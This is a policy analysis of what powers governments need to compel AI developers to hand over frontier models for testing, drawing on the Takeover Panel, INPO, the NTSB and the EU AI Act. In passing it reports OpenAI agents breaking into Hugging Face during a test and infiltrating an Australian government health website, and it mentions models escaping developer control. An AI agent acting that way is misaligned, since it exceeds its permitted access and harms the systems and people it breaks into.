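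Parker and Nielsen studied how businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They report that seeing the commission as a threat had some influence on how businesses managed compliance, and that seeing it as both strong and fair also improved their attitudes. Only a minority regarded it as responsive. Firms that already took compliance seriously may have been more willing to call the commission fair, so the favourable opinion could be a result of good compliance as well as a cause.

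Even inspectors who want to be responsive can find it hard. In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) studied inspectors through observations, interviews and a survey. The inspectors treated comparable cases differently, and obstacles in their work kept them from using the style they thought most suitable. Businesses also tended to find them more coercive than the inspectors intended. AISI's staff have a better chance of avoiding such misunderstandings because they deal with a handful of companies and can speak to them every week. But a developer might still take a friendly request as a threat if it came through a minister's office.

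The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of research on deterring corporate crime. It converted 80 estimates from 58 studies to a common scale so that they could be combined, and sorted them into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of several measures.

Schell-Busey and colleagues found that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that the result varied with the type of study and estimate. Combinations of measures had a consistent, significant effect on both companies and individuals. They suggest that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element may substantially reduce offending, and that a mixture of interventions, which they compare to responsive regulation, will probably reduce it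 most.

John Braithwaite lists the review on his website as evidence that responsive regulation is effective. The review supports that claim less directly than the listing suggests, because a regulator that inspected, advised and fined a firm all at once would count as combining measures, even though it had not moved up a pyramid from persuasion to punishment. In his reply published with the review, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) accepted that researchers still had to work out what kind of mixture works and how to combine punishment with persuasion.

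In their review, Schell-Busey and colleagues found that researchers defined corporate crime inconsistently, which makes the studies hard to combine. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public programmes, gives the review a "low" confidence rating. The review also concentrated on formal legal interventions, so it offers little evidence about persuasion by a body without legal backing. In 2020, Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* described the overall success of responsive regulation as still unclear.

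### The City of London's Takeover Panel

Four organisations resemble AISI more closely than these enforcement agencies do, because they rely on specialist judgement and other bodies hold some or all of the legal powers. Of the four, Britain's Takeover Panel did the most without a statute. The City of London, the country's financial centre, set it up in 1968 to supervise takeover bids for companies whose shares the public could buy. It applied a written code meant to ensure, for example, that bidders offered small shareholders the same terms as large ones. Until 2006 it had no statutory power to demand documents, stop a bid or punish anyone.

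In the summer of 1968, when the Panel was only months old, two leading City firms, Morgan Grenfell and Cazenove, helped American Tobacco buy shares in the cigarette maker Gallaher. The Panel ruled that the firms had broken its code, but they disputed the ruling and suffered no serious penalty. Politicians began to talk about legislation. In 1969 the City gave the Panel a new chairman and a full-time staff, and the Stock Exchange and other City bodies agreed to discipline members that broke the Panel's code.

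This backing made it possible to exclude offenders from the market. A bidder needs a bank to advise it and a broker to buy shares, and a listed company needs the exchange. An offender could hardly carry out a takeover in London if the bodies that controlled banks and brokers told them not to deal with it. People in the City called this exclusion "cold-shouldering". The Panel itself could reprimand an offender, but exclusion depended on the Stock Exchange and the authorities that licensed financial firms. In the Panel's last years without statutory powers, the Financial Services Authority, then the main financial regulator, required the firms it supervised not to act for clients who were unlikely to follow the code.

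By the 1980s, the Panel could make a large company pay for a breach. It found that Guinness had broken the code during its 1986 takeover of Distillers, when an associate bought Distillers shares at a higher price than Guinness had offered other shareholders. Guinness challenged the Panel's procedure in court and lost, and in 1989 it had to pay about £85 million to former Distillers shareholders. In a separate case in December 1986, the Court of Appeal had agreed to review the Panel's decisions because the Panel exercised "immense power de facto" despite having no legal authority.

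The Panel lacked statutory powers in both the Gallaher and Guinness cases, so the contrast between them is some evidence that exclusion mattered. The comparison is imperfect because by 1986 the Panel also had almost 20 years of rulings behind it, and City firms had grown used to obeying it. Those firms also wanted to keep Parliament out, so the threat of legislation supported the Panel alongside the risk of exclusion. Parliament gave the Panel powers to demand information and issue binding directions in 2006 to comply with a European directive on takeovers, not because exclusion had stopped working.

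AISI would need partners that every developer depends on. The nearest equivalents to the City's banks are the companies that rent out the computing power models run on. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all develop models themselves and have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. A City bank that turned away one bidder could expect to find another client, but these companies would be penalising themselves or their own investments.

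### Nuclear operators and their regulator

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years to look for unsafe practices. INPO then rates the plant and shares the ratings privately with the companies' chief executives. A manager who neglects safety has to face peers who know how the work should be done.

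Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title refers to the position of nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island, when a serious accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also called the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

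The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets access to American nuclear power plants through membership, and every operator has joined. It can recommend changes but can't order a plant to close. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a legal right of access, which it uses to keep inspectors at the plants, and legal powers to shut plants down, fine their owners or withdraw their licences. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO therefore had reason to fear action by the NRC.

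The evidence that INPO itself made plants safer is weaker than the account of how it works. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no group of American operators stayed outside INPO for comparison. Serious accidents are too rare to reveal a small change in risk. King and Lenox also note that regulation protected nuclear companies from much of the competition that other industries face. An electricity company with its own territory would not lose customers by telling another company how to run a reactor more safely.

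CAISI is a little like INPO, because it sits in the same department as the officials who restricted Anthropic's exports in 2026. But the NRC publishes the rules it enforces and constantly inspects plants, while the Commerce Department had no safety rules for frontier models and no inspectors at AI companies. INPO can therefore tell a plant's managers roughly what would make the NRC intervene, but CAISI could not have told Anthropic what would lead the department to restrict its exports.

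### Accident investigators who can compel evidence

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the legal power to demand evidence, which AISI lacks, but it cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. It investigates air crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Its investigators can enter accident sites, examine wreckage and records, demand testimony and documents, and go to court if someone refuses. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other regulators can order those changes and punish companies that do not make them.

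The NTSB still relies heavily on cooperation. It invites manufacturers, airlines and trade unions to join an investigation as "parties" because their engineers understand the equipment. In return, these organisations learn early what went wrong and can start fixing it. They must follow the board's rules, including a ban on releasing information about the investigation without approval.

In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had publicly discussed the cause. Tesla said it had decided to withdraw. The removal did not affect the NTSB's legal power to obtain information from Tesla, and the board completed the investigation in 2020. AISI would find it much harder to end a partnership, because it has no other source of unreleased models.

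Tesla's case also shows that the board can do little when a company ignores its recommendations. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using automated driving features in conditions the companies had not designed them for. By February 2020, five had replied and Tesla had not. The board's chairman complained in public, which was all he could do. The transport department must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons if it rejects them, but private companies have no such duty.

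Regulators sometimes decline recommendations too. For many years, the board urged the FAA to require separate seats and restraints for children under two on aircraft. The FAA refused, partly because it expected some families to drive instead if they had to buy another ticket, and driving is more dangerous. This was reasonable, and a board with the power to direct the FAA might have made travel less safe, because an investigator who concentrates on one kind of accident does not have to weigh every consequence of a rule.

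The NTSB's record cannot show how often companies would cooperate if it had no power over evidence, because companies deal with it knowing that it has that power. The record does show that an agency can have a legal right to information and still work closely with companies on technical questions for decades. This is some evidence against the fear that, if AISI could compel disclosure, companies would give it only the documents named in the statute.

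### Reports that protect pilots from punishment

Pilots and air traffic controllers make many mistakes that cause no accident and that nobody else notices. The FAA started a programme for reporting them in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and looks for recurring hazards.

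NASA has no power to demand a report, order a change or punish a pilot. The FAA can carry out inspections, issue orders and impose penalties in aviation, but it has promised to limit its use of these powers. It does not use the reports as evidence in enforcement cases unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years.

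A pilot gains from this protection only because the FAA can punish her. Suppose a suspension would cost her $15,000 and she thinks the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of discovering her mistake. Reporting it is then worth $1,500 to her, on top of any satisfaction she gets from making flying safer. If the FAA could not suspend licences, she might still report out of a sense of duty, but the protection would be worth nothing to her.

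The system has collected well over a million reports, but it cannot measure how often errors happen. A rise in reports about a runway may mean the runway has become more dangerous or that more pilots have heard about the programme. AISI's count of tested models has a similar weakness, since it leaves out refusals of access.

A confidential reporting system could collect reports of near misses from AI companies' employees, who might know of a failed safeguard or a worrying internal test. It could not easily replace access to a model. A pilot's account of a confusing instruction is useful by itself, but testers who have only an engineer's description of a model have nothing to run. Employees may also fear their employer more than a regulator, and a government agency's promise to waive its own penalties would not protect their jobs.

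### Which comparisons carry over to frontier AI

None of the four bodies worked in a setting where every power was missing. The table shows who held each power.

| Body | Access power | Direction power | Sanction power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover Panel, 1968–2006 | Nobody gave it one by statute; City firms cooperated to protect their standing | None in law, though bidders usually obeyed its rulings | The Panel could reprimand; the Stock Exchange and financial regulators could exclude |
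| INPO | INPO through membership; the NRC by law | NRC | NRC |
| NTSB | NTSB | FAA and other regulators | FAA and other regulators |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | FAA, not NASA | FAA | FAA |

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the chemical industry, which weakens the most pessimistic reading of Responsible Care. In an industry of 1,500 companies, most can expect others to protect the industry's reputation. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the common benefit enough to contribute more than their share. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry instead of the firm responsible. A leading AI developer would suffer a large part of that harm after a disaster, even one that a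 rival had caused.

By number of companies, then, AI developers look more like nuclear operators. But nuclear operators faced little competition, while AI developers are racing one another. A company that shared its best safety methods, or delayed a launch to fix a flaw, might lose customers to a competitor. The INPO comparison therefore carries over poorly where it depends on peers helping one another. Where it depends on a regulator behind the reviewer, it would still apply if such a regulator existed, because that doesn't require friendly competitors.

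Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, so membership was no sign of good performance. This finding applies regardless of how many firms an industry has. A developer may likewise seek government testing because its models carry greater risks or attract more criticism. Its participation therefore gives the public little evidence of how safe its models are, and officials who praise participation alone risk providing the smokescreen that King and Lenox described.

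Other schemes are poor comparisons because they worked too slowly. INPO's visits come about two years apart, and a developer may release several models in that time. Responsible Care had existed for about a dozen years before the industry could point to third-party verification of its new security programme. The Takeover Panel is the best match, because it had to rule while a bid was under way, often within days. It could do this because its staff knew the code and the market, and because the firms that enforced exclusion did not wait for a trial. Quick decisions are possible without a statute, provided the partners have agreed in advance what they will do.

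The Panel also dealt with foreign companies, as American Tobacco's purchase of Gallaher shares shows. But a foreign bidder needed London's banks and brokers to buy a British company, whereas a Californian developer can finish and launch a model without help from anyone in Britain. Cold-shouldering would be easier for the American government, which buys AI services and has jurisdiction over the leading Western developers, than for the British one. The NTSB, INPO and NASA all work mainly with companies and people under American jurisdiction, so their experience is also more relevant to CAISI than to AISI.

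The Takeover Panel had a code and the NRC has published rules, but frontier AI has no agreed safety standard, which most weakens comparisons that involve punishment. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed when people already think the law's content is right, accept the authority of those who made it, and agree with it about who deserves blame. He draws this hypothesis from earlier theories and close studies of how communities comply, but does not test it. If he is right, tit-for-tat is currently a poor fit for AI developers. British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds, and a developer punished for releasing a model it sincerely considered safe would probably feel wronged.

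NTSB staff can recover a flight recorder before anyone has decided whether the aircraft was safe enough, and a testing body could examine a model on the same basis. It would need agreement on which models to request and by what date, but not on how dangerous a model must be before a government should block it. The comparison with the NTSB's access power therefore holds despite the lack of a standard and the small number of firms. It also holds despite the pace of releases, if the testing body can obtain models early enough. The comparison is weaker for Britain, because a legal demand works best on companies with staff or property within reach of the courts. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices in London, which gives British courts some power over them.

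The records of these bodies don't show how a developer would respond if the British government demanded access to a model and the US government asked the developer to refuse. No foreign government asked bidders to ignore the Takeover Panel or told American airlines to withhold a flight recorder from the NTSB.

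## Who should hold the powers if governments create them

American aviation law gives accident investigators the power to obtain evidence and leaves orders and penalties to another agency. A government that legislates for frontier AI must similarly decide who can demand access to a model, who can stop its release and who can punish a developer that refuses. The European Union has made these choices in law, while Britain, Australia and the United States have only proposals. The proposals differ most on whether the body that tests models should also enforce the rules.

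### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 88 gives the European Commission the sole power to enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

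The Act sets out these steps:

1. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands anything (Article 91).
2. The Commission can require documents and other information by a deadline (also Article 91).
3. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself (Article 92). It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code.
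4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" (Article 93).
5. The Commission can restrict the supply of the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled (also Article 93).

The Commission can back every compulsory step with a fine. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The Commission can fine a developer for giving false information or refusing access, as well as for breaching the safety duties, so it can punish obstruction without proving that the model is dangerous.

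The Commission therefore has all three kinds of power, and the steps look much like an enforcement pyramid. The AI Office can return to dialogue with the developer before it asks for access and again before the Commission orders a measure. If the developer offers during these talks to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model only if the documents leave it unsure whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It does not provide for routine tests of every new model. The Act also applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so the AI Office may not be able to use it to demand access to a model that nobody in Europe can use yet. AISI has no legal powers, but it often gets access to models earlier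 than the AI Office could count on getting it.

By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, and no fine or forced withdrawal appears to have become public. Even a vigorous regulator would probably need longer than that to take a disputed case from the first request to a fine. The lower steps are harder to observe, because the AI Office can hold a dialogue or ask for documents without announcing it.

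### What Britain's cyber security bill would allow

The nearest British equivalent is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the rules that twelve regulators enforce on the security of essential services and digital providers, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment on AI, and press accounts of it differ widely.

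Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models. Ministers could sanction companies that did not comply. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power, which lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, the chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, thinks the clause is too weak. He reports that when an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

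The narrower account fits the government's stated purpose better. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment should help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Miller also quotes the condition that triggers the power, while Smith only summarizes the clause.

Both writers may be partly right, because the government plans to follow the clause with secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. Smith explains that the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. The secondary legislation would determine how far ministers could then go, and the government has promised to discuss it with industry first.

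The clause is therefore best understood as a limited power to access information about an incident that has already happened. Neither account describes a right for AISI to receive models before release. Even on Smith's reading, the bill covers a developer because an essential service uses its model, and by then the model is normally on the market. Miller says reports of near misses would remain voluntary.

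Some members of the House of Lords wanted to give AISI powers of its own. A UK Parliament amendment paper refers to a clause Lord Clement-Jones proposed, titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Lord Tarassenko also proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government rejected a single regulator.

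The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Lords had added the provision on AI agents and returned the bill to the Commons for MPs to debate. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming".

### Separate regulators in Britain and Australia

The Commons committee that examined AI safety in November proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session, in addition to the cyber bill, and a regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, this regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks could not be controlled. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept.

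The committee listed the lack of a statutory power to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. Under its plan, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A significant change to a system's abilities or safeguards would lead to a new assessment. This would address the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry that the released model might differ from the one testers saw.

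The committee also wanted the rules to apply while a model was still in development. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The harm occurred before any release, so a regulator whose powers began at launch would have been too late to prevent it.

Australia announced a similar division of roles on 10 November 2026. A new regulator would enforce the law, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers that wished to operate in Australia would have six duties:

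- to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- to identify and manage serious risks
- to allow independent evaluation of their models
- to notify the government of incidents rapidly
- to publish a safety and security framework
- to adapt as standards and rules change

The announcement followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website. The government called the company's disclosure inadequate. It promised "significant penalties" for developers that broke the new rules, but it published no draft law, start date or definition of a frontier developer. It also did not say how evaluators would get access to models without exposing trade secrets. None of the six duties gives the regulator the power to block a release, so in this respect the Australian plan is milder than the committee's.

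### American proposals

Anthropic has proposed that a judge make the final decision. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in autumn 2026. The framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review these developers and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

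Before the government could halt a model, it would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend models.

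Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June without going to court. But Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* shares its concern. It describes the export controls as a "kill switch" and argues that a new AI law would mean little if the administration could still bypass it by letter. Brookings wants Congress to hold export orders on AI to the same standards as the rest of the regulatory system.

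Other proposals would make testing compulsory but give the tester little power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. A developer might benefit from answering questions slowly until the deadline passed. Congress could prevent this by starting the review period only when the developer had supplied everything the testers needed.

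The framework relies on private assessors, and there are not yet enough of them. The institute thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI, which tests models for the government, into a regulator that licenses frontier developers and enforces safety standards.

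| Design | Who could obtain a model | Who could stop a release | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |
| Commons committee | Independent evaluators | New regulator | Details for a future bill |
| Australian plan | Independent evaluators | No power announced | New regulator |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No penalties in Baker Botts' summary |
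| Framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | CAISI | Nobody at the testing stage | Courts, through liability for severe harm |
| ControlAI | AISI | AISI | AISI |

American politics may decide which of these designs survives. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build new models. Leadership Now Project, a business group, called for government authority to halt models that risk catastrophe. The federal advice on incidents is still voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that three agencies published in October for organisations that train or test AI agents.

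### Whether testers should also enforce

The usual argument for separating testing from enforcement is that developers will speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. An engineer who is unsure whether a safeguard works may show it to a tester who wants to help repair it, but she will be more careful if the same tester can fine her employer. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should become legally independent but not a regulator, because regulatory powers would undermine the trust its work with industry depends on.

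The institute based its design on the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health data. The law makes her independent of the health ministry, but the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce data protection law. Under this design, AISI could tell ministers unwelcome things without worrying about its position, and companies could still consult it without facing an enforcement officer.

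Separation may also make testers more honest. If AISI licensed a model and later found a serious flaw in it, the finding would show that its own decision had been wrong. A tester with no part in that decision would have less reason to play the flaw down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* goes further and recommends separating the people who write safety specifications, those who run the infrastructure and those who evaluate models, with the specifications funded only by money from outside the industry. It also warns that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, which is a reason not to let one body write the tests, grade them and punish developers that fail.

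But separating testing from enforcement protects candour only if developers believe the testers will not pass on what they are told. Under the Commons committee's plan, AISI would provide evidence for decisions that a regulator would enforce. Developers would realise that anything they admitted to AISI could reach the regulator, and their lawyers would want to attend meetings that now involve only engineers.

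A complete barrier between the two bodies would be worse. AISI might learn that a model could help someone attack a power station, while the only body able to stop its release didn't know. Splitting the roles would also take more time and expertise. The regulator would need enough specialists to understand the findings, so Britain would be hiring two teams from the same small group of people. ControlAI's proposal avoids these problems because the body that finds a flaw can also act on it.

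Suppose a developer has found a flaw in its own model. Help from the testers is worth 4 to the developer, the penalty for the flaw is 10, and the testers have a 20 per cent chance of finding it if the developer stays silent.

| Rule | Result if it discloses | Expected result if it stays silent | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can punish what the developer discloses | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | stays silent |
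| The regulator cannot use the disclosure | 4 | −2 | discloses |
| The regulator can use it, and concealment adds a penalty of 30 | −6 | 0.2 × −40 = −8 | discloses |

A law can therefore restore candour by protecting disclosure or by punishing concealment. Whether punishment works depends heavily on the testers' chance of finding the flaw. If that chance were 10 per cent instead of 20, the developer would lose only 4 on average by staying silent, so it would not disclose the flaw.

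An Australian parliamentary committee favoured the first method and recommended expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict how an enforcer can use information that a company volunteers about unauthorised activity. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement does not mention these protections, although the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar. American pilots who report their own mistakes have had a comparable protection since the 1970s.

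Anthropic's 72-hour rule suggests a way to combine protection with safety. Evaluators would tell only the developer about ordinary weaknesses while it fixed them, but would have to report an imminent danger. Developers would know in advance which kinds of findings had to be reported. They might still dispute whether a particular danger was imminent, so the law would have to leave that judgement to the evaluators.

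The fear that developers would be less candid with a regulator is mainly a prediction, because no country has yet turned a trusted AI testing body into a regulator and recorded how developers reacted. American accident investigators have long cooperated with manufacturers, which supports giving testers the power to require access but not the power to fine. However, someone must be able to penalise refusals, or the access power will amount to a request. A separate regulator or a court could do this without reading the test results, since it would only need to know whether the developer had provided the model on time.

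### The deterrence trap

A severe power may not help the testers even if Parliament or Congress grants it. In 1981 the legal scholar John Coffee described one reason, which later writers call the deterrence trap. When a violation is profitable and hard to detect, the fine needed to deter it may exceed what the company can pay. Officials also hesitate to impose a ruinous fine because it would hurt employees and customers as well as the managers responsible for the violation.

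Suppose a developer gains €200 million by secretly weakening a safeguard after the government has tested it, and there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will notice. The fine would have to exceed €4 billion to deter the developer, because 5 per cent of €4 billion is €200 million. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €900 million, so the expected fine is €45 million.

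An open refusal to hand over a model is easier to deter. The testers notice it at once, so a fine would be certain, and one just above €200 million would outweigh the same gain. The EU's limit on fines is well above that amount. Fines therefore work better against withheld models than against hidden changes, which require better detection or employees who can safely report them.

Shutdown powers raise a similar problem. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would have let regulations give ministers "last-resort powers". ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* explains that ministers could have ordered the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems those centres used, in a security or operational emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

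A power to close data centres might be worth having in an emergency, but it would do little to make a developer share its next model. A data centre may serve hospitals, banks and thousands of businesses that have no dispute with AISI. No minister would close one because a model had arrived ten days late, and the developer would know this.

Anthropic's draft bill could leave a similar gap. The government could stop a model that threatened to harm 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but Baker Botts observes that no publicly reported incident at the leading developers has caused harm on that scale. Refusing a test would fall well below that threshold, and the government might need access to the model to prove that it was dangerous. The bill avoids this problem only if its requirement for regular outside evaluation carries penalties that a court would readily enforce.

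### Parker's compliance trap

Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, described a political version of the problem in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006). She studied how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforced the law against cartels, in which rival companies secretly fix prices. Fines alone were unlikely to be large enough to deter cartels, so the commission also needed businesses to accept that price-fixing was morally wrong. Many businesses regarded it as a technical offence at most.

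If a regulator in this position condemns offenders publicly, they may feel unfairly stigmatised and ask politicians to weaken it. If it treats the matter as routine, it confirms that the offence is not very serious. Parker argues that responsive regulation cannot solve this problem by itself, because the regulator depends on political support for the moral seriousness of the law.

AI testing is exposed to this trap because developers and governments do not agree on how safe a model must be. If a regulator fined a popular company for submitting a model late, customers might see a paperwork dispute that had delayed a useful product. The company could ask why Britain was punishing a firm that had done nothing dangerous, and ministers who wanted its investment would have a reason to listen.

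Testers can reduce the risk by making requests whose purpose is easy to understand. Few voters would object to a rule that specialists must see a model with unusual biological or hacking abilities before criminals can use it. Anthropic's list of biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control has this advantage, though its threshold for stopping a release is very high.

Public opinion may also be changing. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Their concerns probably ranged from electricity bills to jobs, so the poll is weak evidence that they support penalties over model access. A legislature would do better to decide in public what developers must provide before it asks a regulator to punish those that fail to.

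### Market access as leverage

Another difficulty for Britain and Australia is that the developers whose models they most want to test are mainly foreign. Neither government can stop an American company from training a model in California. Apart from acting against any local offices and staff, the strongest thing either can do is keep the company's products out of its own market.

A developer has much more to lose from a suspension in the EU, which has about 450 million people, than in Britain, which has nearly 70 million. But a country that suspends a model also harms itself. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that defenders need the best ones to find security flaws before attackers do. A suspension might keep one dangerous model out of British companies while foreign criminals went on using it.

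According to Smith, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith attributes the delays to regulatory friction.

The figures support the more modest conclusion that the EU's much stricter law had not driven most models away. Developers brought 89 per cent of releases to the EU without such a delay, compared with 93 per cent to Britain. Britain had no law on frontier models, so its remaining 7 per cent must have had other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial plans. If those causes affected the EU equally, its AI rules would account for at most four percentage points of its remaining 11 per cent. The percentages also count a short delay to a minor model the same as the loss of an important one. The Commission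 could not impose fines until August 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how developers will behave now that it can.

A developer that can credibly threaten to leave the market also has leverage over the government. If ministers believe that a testing law would leave their hospitals and businesses without the best models, they may not pass one. The EU figure suggests that such warnings deserve some scepticism, though a smaller country would take a larger risk by discounting them.

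Governments could increase their leverage by acting together. In the earlier example, a developer lost 19 by sharing a model against the White House's wishes, but only 15 by leaving Britain. If other countries joined Britain in its demand, and their markets were worth another 10 to the developer, it would lose 25 by leaving them all. The developer would then do better to share the model, provided that the joint penalty for staying and refusing was also above 19. The US government could still respond by raising its own penalty.

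The Commons committee seems to have seen value in such a coalition. It asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access. It did not want talks to delay safeguards at home. The countries in a coalition would need to agree on one test and one deadline. Otherwise a developer might face twenty similar requests for the same model, each with its own risk of a leak.

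### An illustrative pyramid for model testing

An enforcement pyramid for model testing would need steps severe enough to influence developers but mild enough that governments would use them. The table shows one possible version and the powers that existed at the start of December 2026.

| Step | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The testing body asks for a model by a set date | Yes, AISI | Yes, CAISI | Yes, through dialogue with the AI Office |
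| 2. It publishes the fact that the developer has not cooperated | Possible without a new law, but not routine | Possible without a new law, but not routine | Not a set step in the AI Act |
| 3. A regulator demands information | No general power; the cyber bill would cover some incidents | No general federal power | Yes, Article 91 |
| 4. Independent experts must be allowed to examine the model | No | No general federal power | Yes, Article 92, in certain cases |
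| 5. A regulator fines the developer for refusing | No | No general federal power | Yes, Article 101 |
| 6. The government suspends supply of the model | No power specific to frontier models | Yes in practice, through export controls, but with no link to testing | Yes, Article 93 |

Britain has only the base of the pyramid, and the United States has the base and an improvised top. Only the EU has the middle steps, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought made the top credible.

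AISI could start using the second step without waiting for Parliament. For example, it could ask for a model 40 days before launch and give the developer ten days to provide it. If nothing arrives, AISI could call the developer and allow another five days. If it still has no access, it could publish one sentence saying that it asked for the named model on a given date and has not received access. Customers, journalists and MPs could then ask the developer for its reasons.

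With new powers, a regulator could demand the developer's own test results on day 18 and order an independent examination on day 22. It could begin daily fines on day 25 if the developer still refused. The developer would have 15 days left before launch, so delay would cost it money without avoiding the test. The regulator would reserve suspension for a model that examiners had found dangerous, or for a developer that defied every earlier step and released an untested model.

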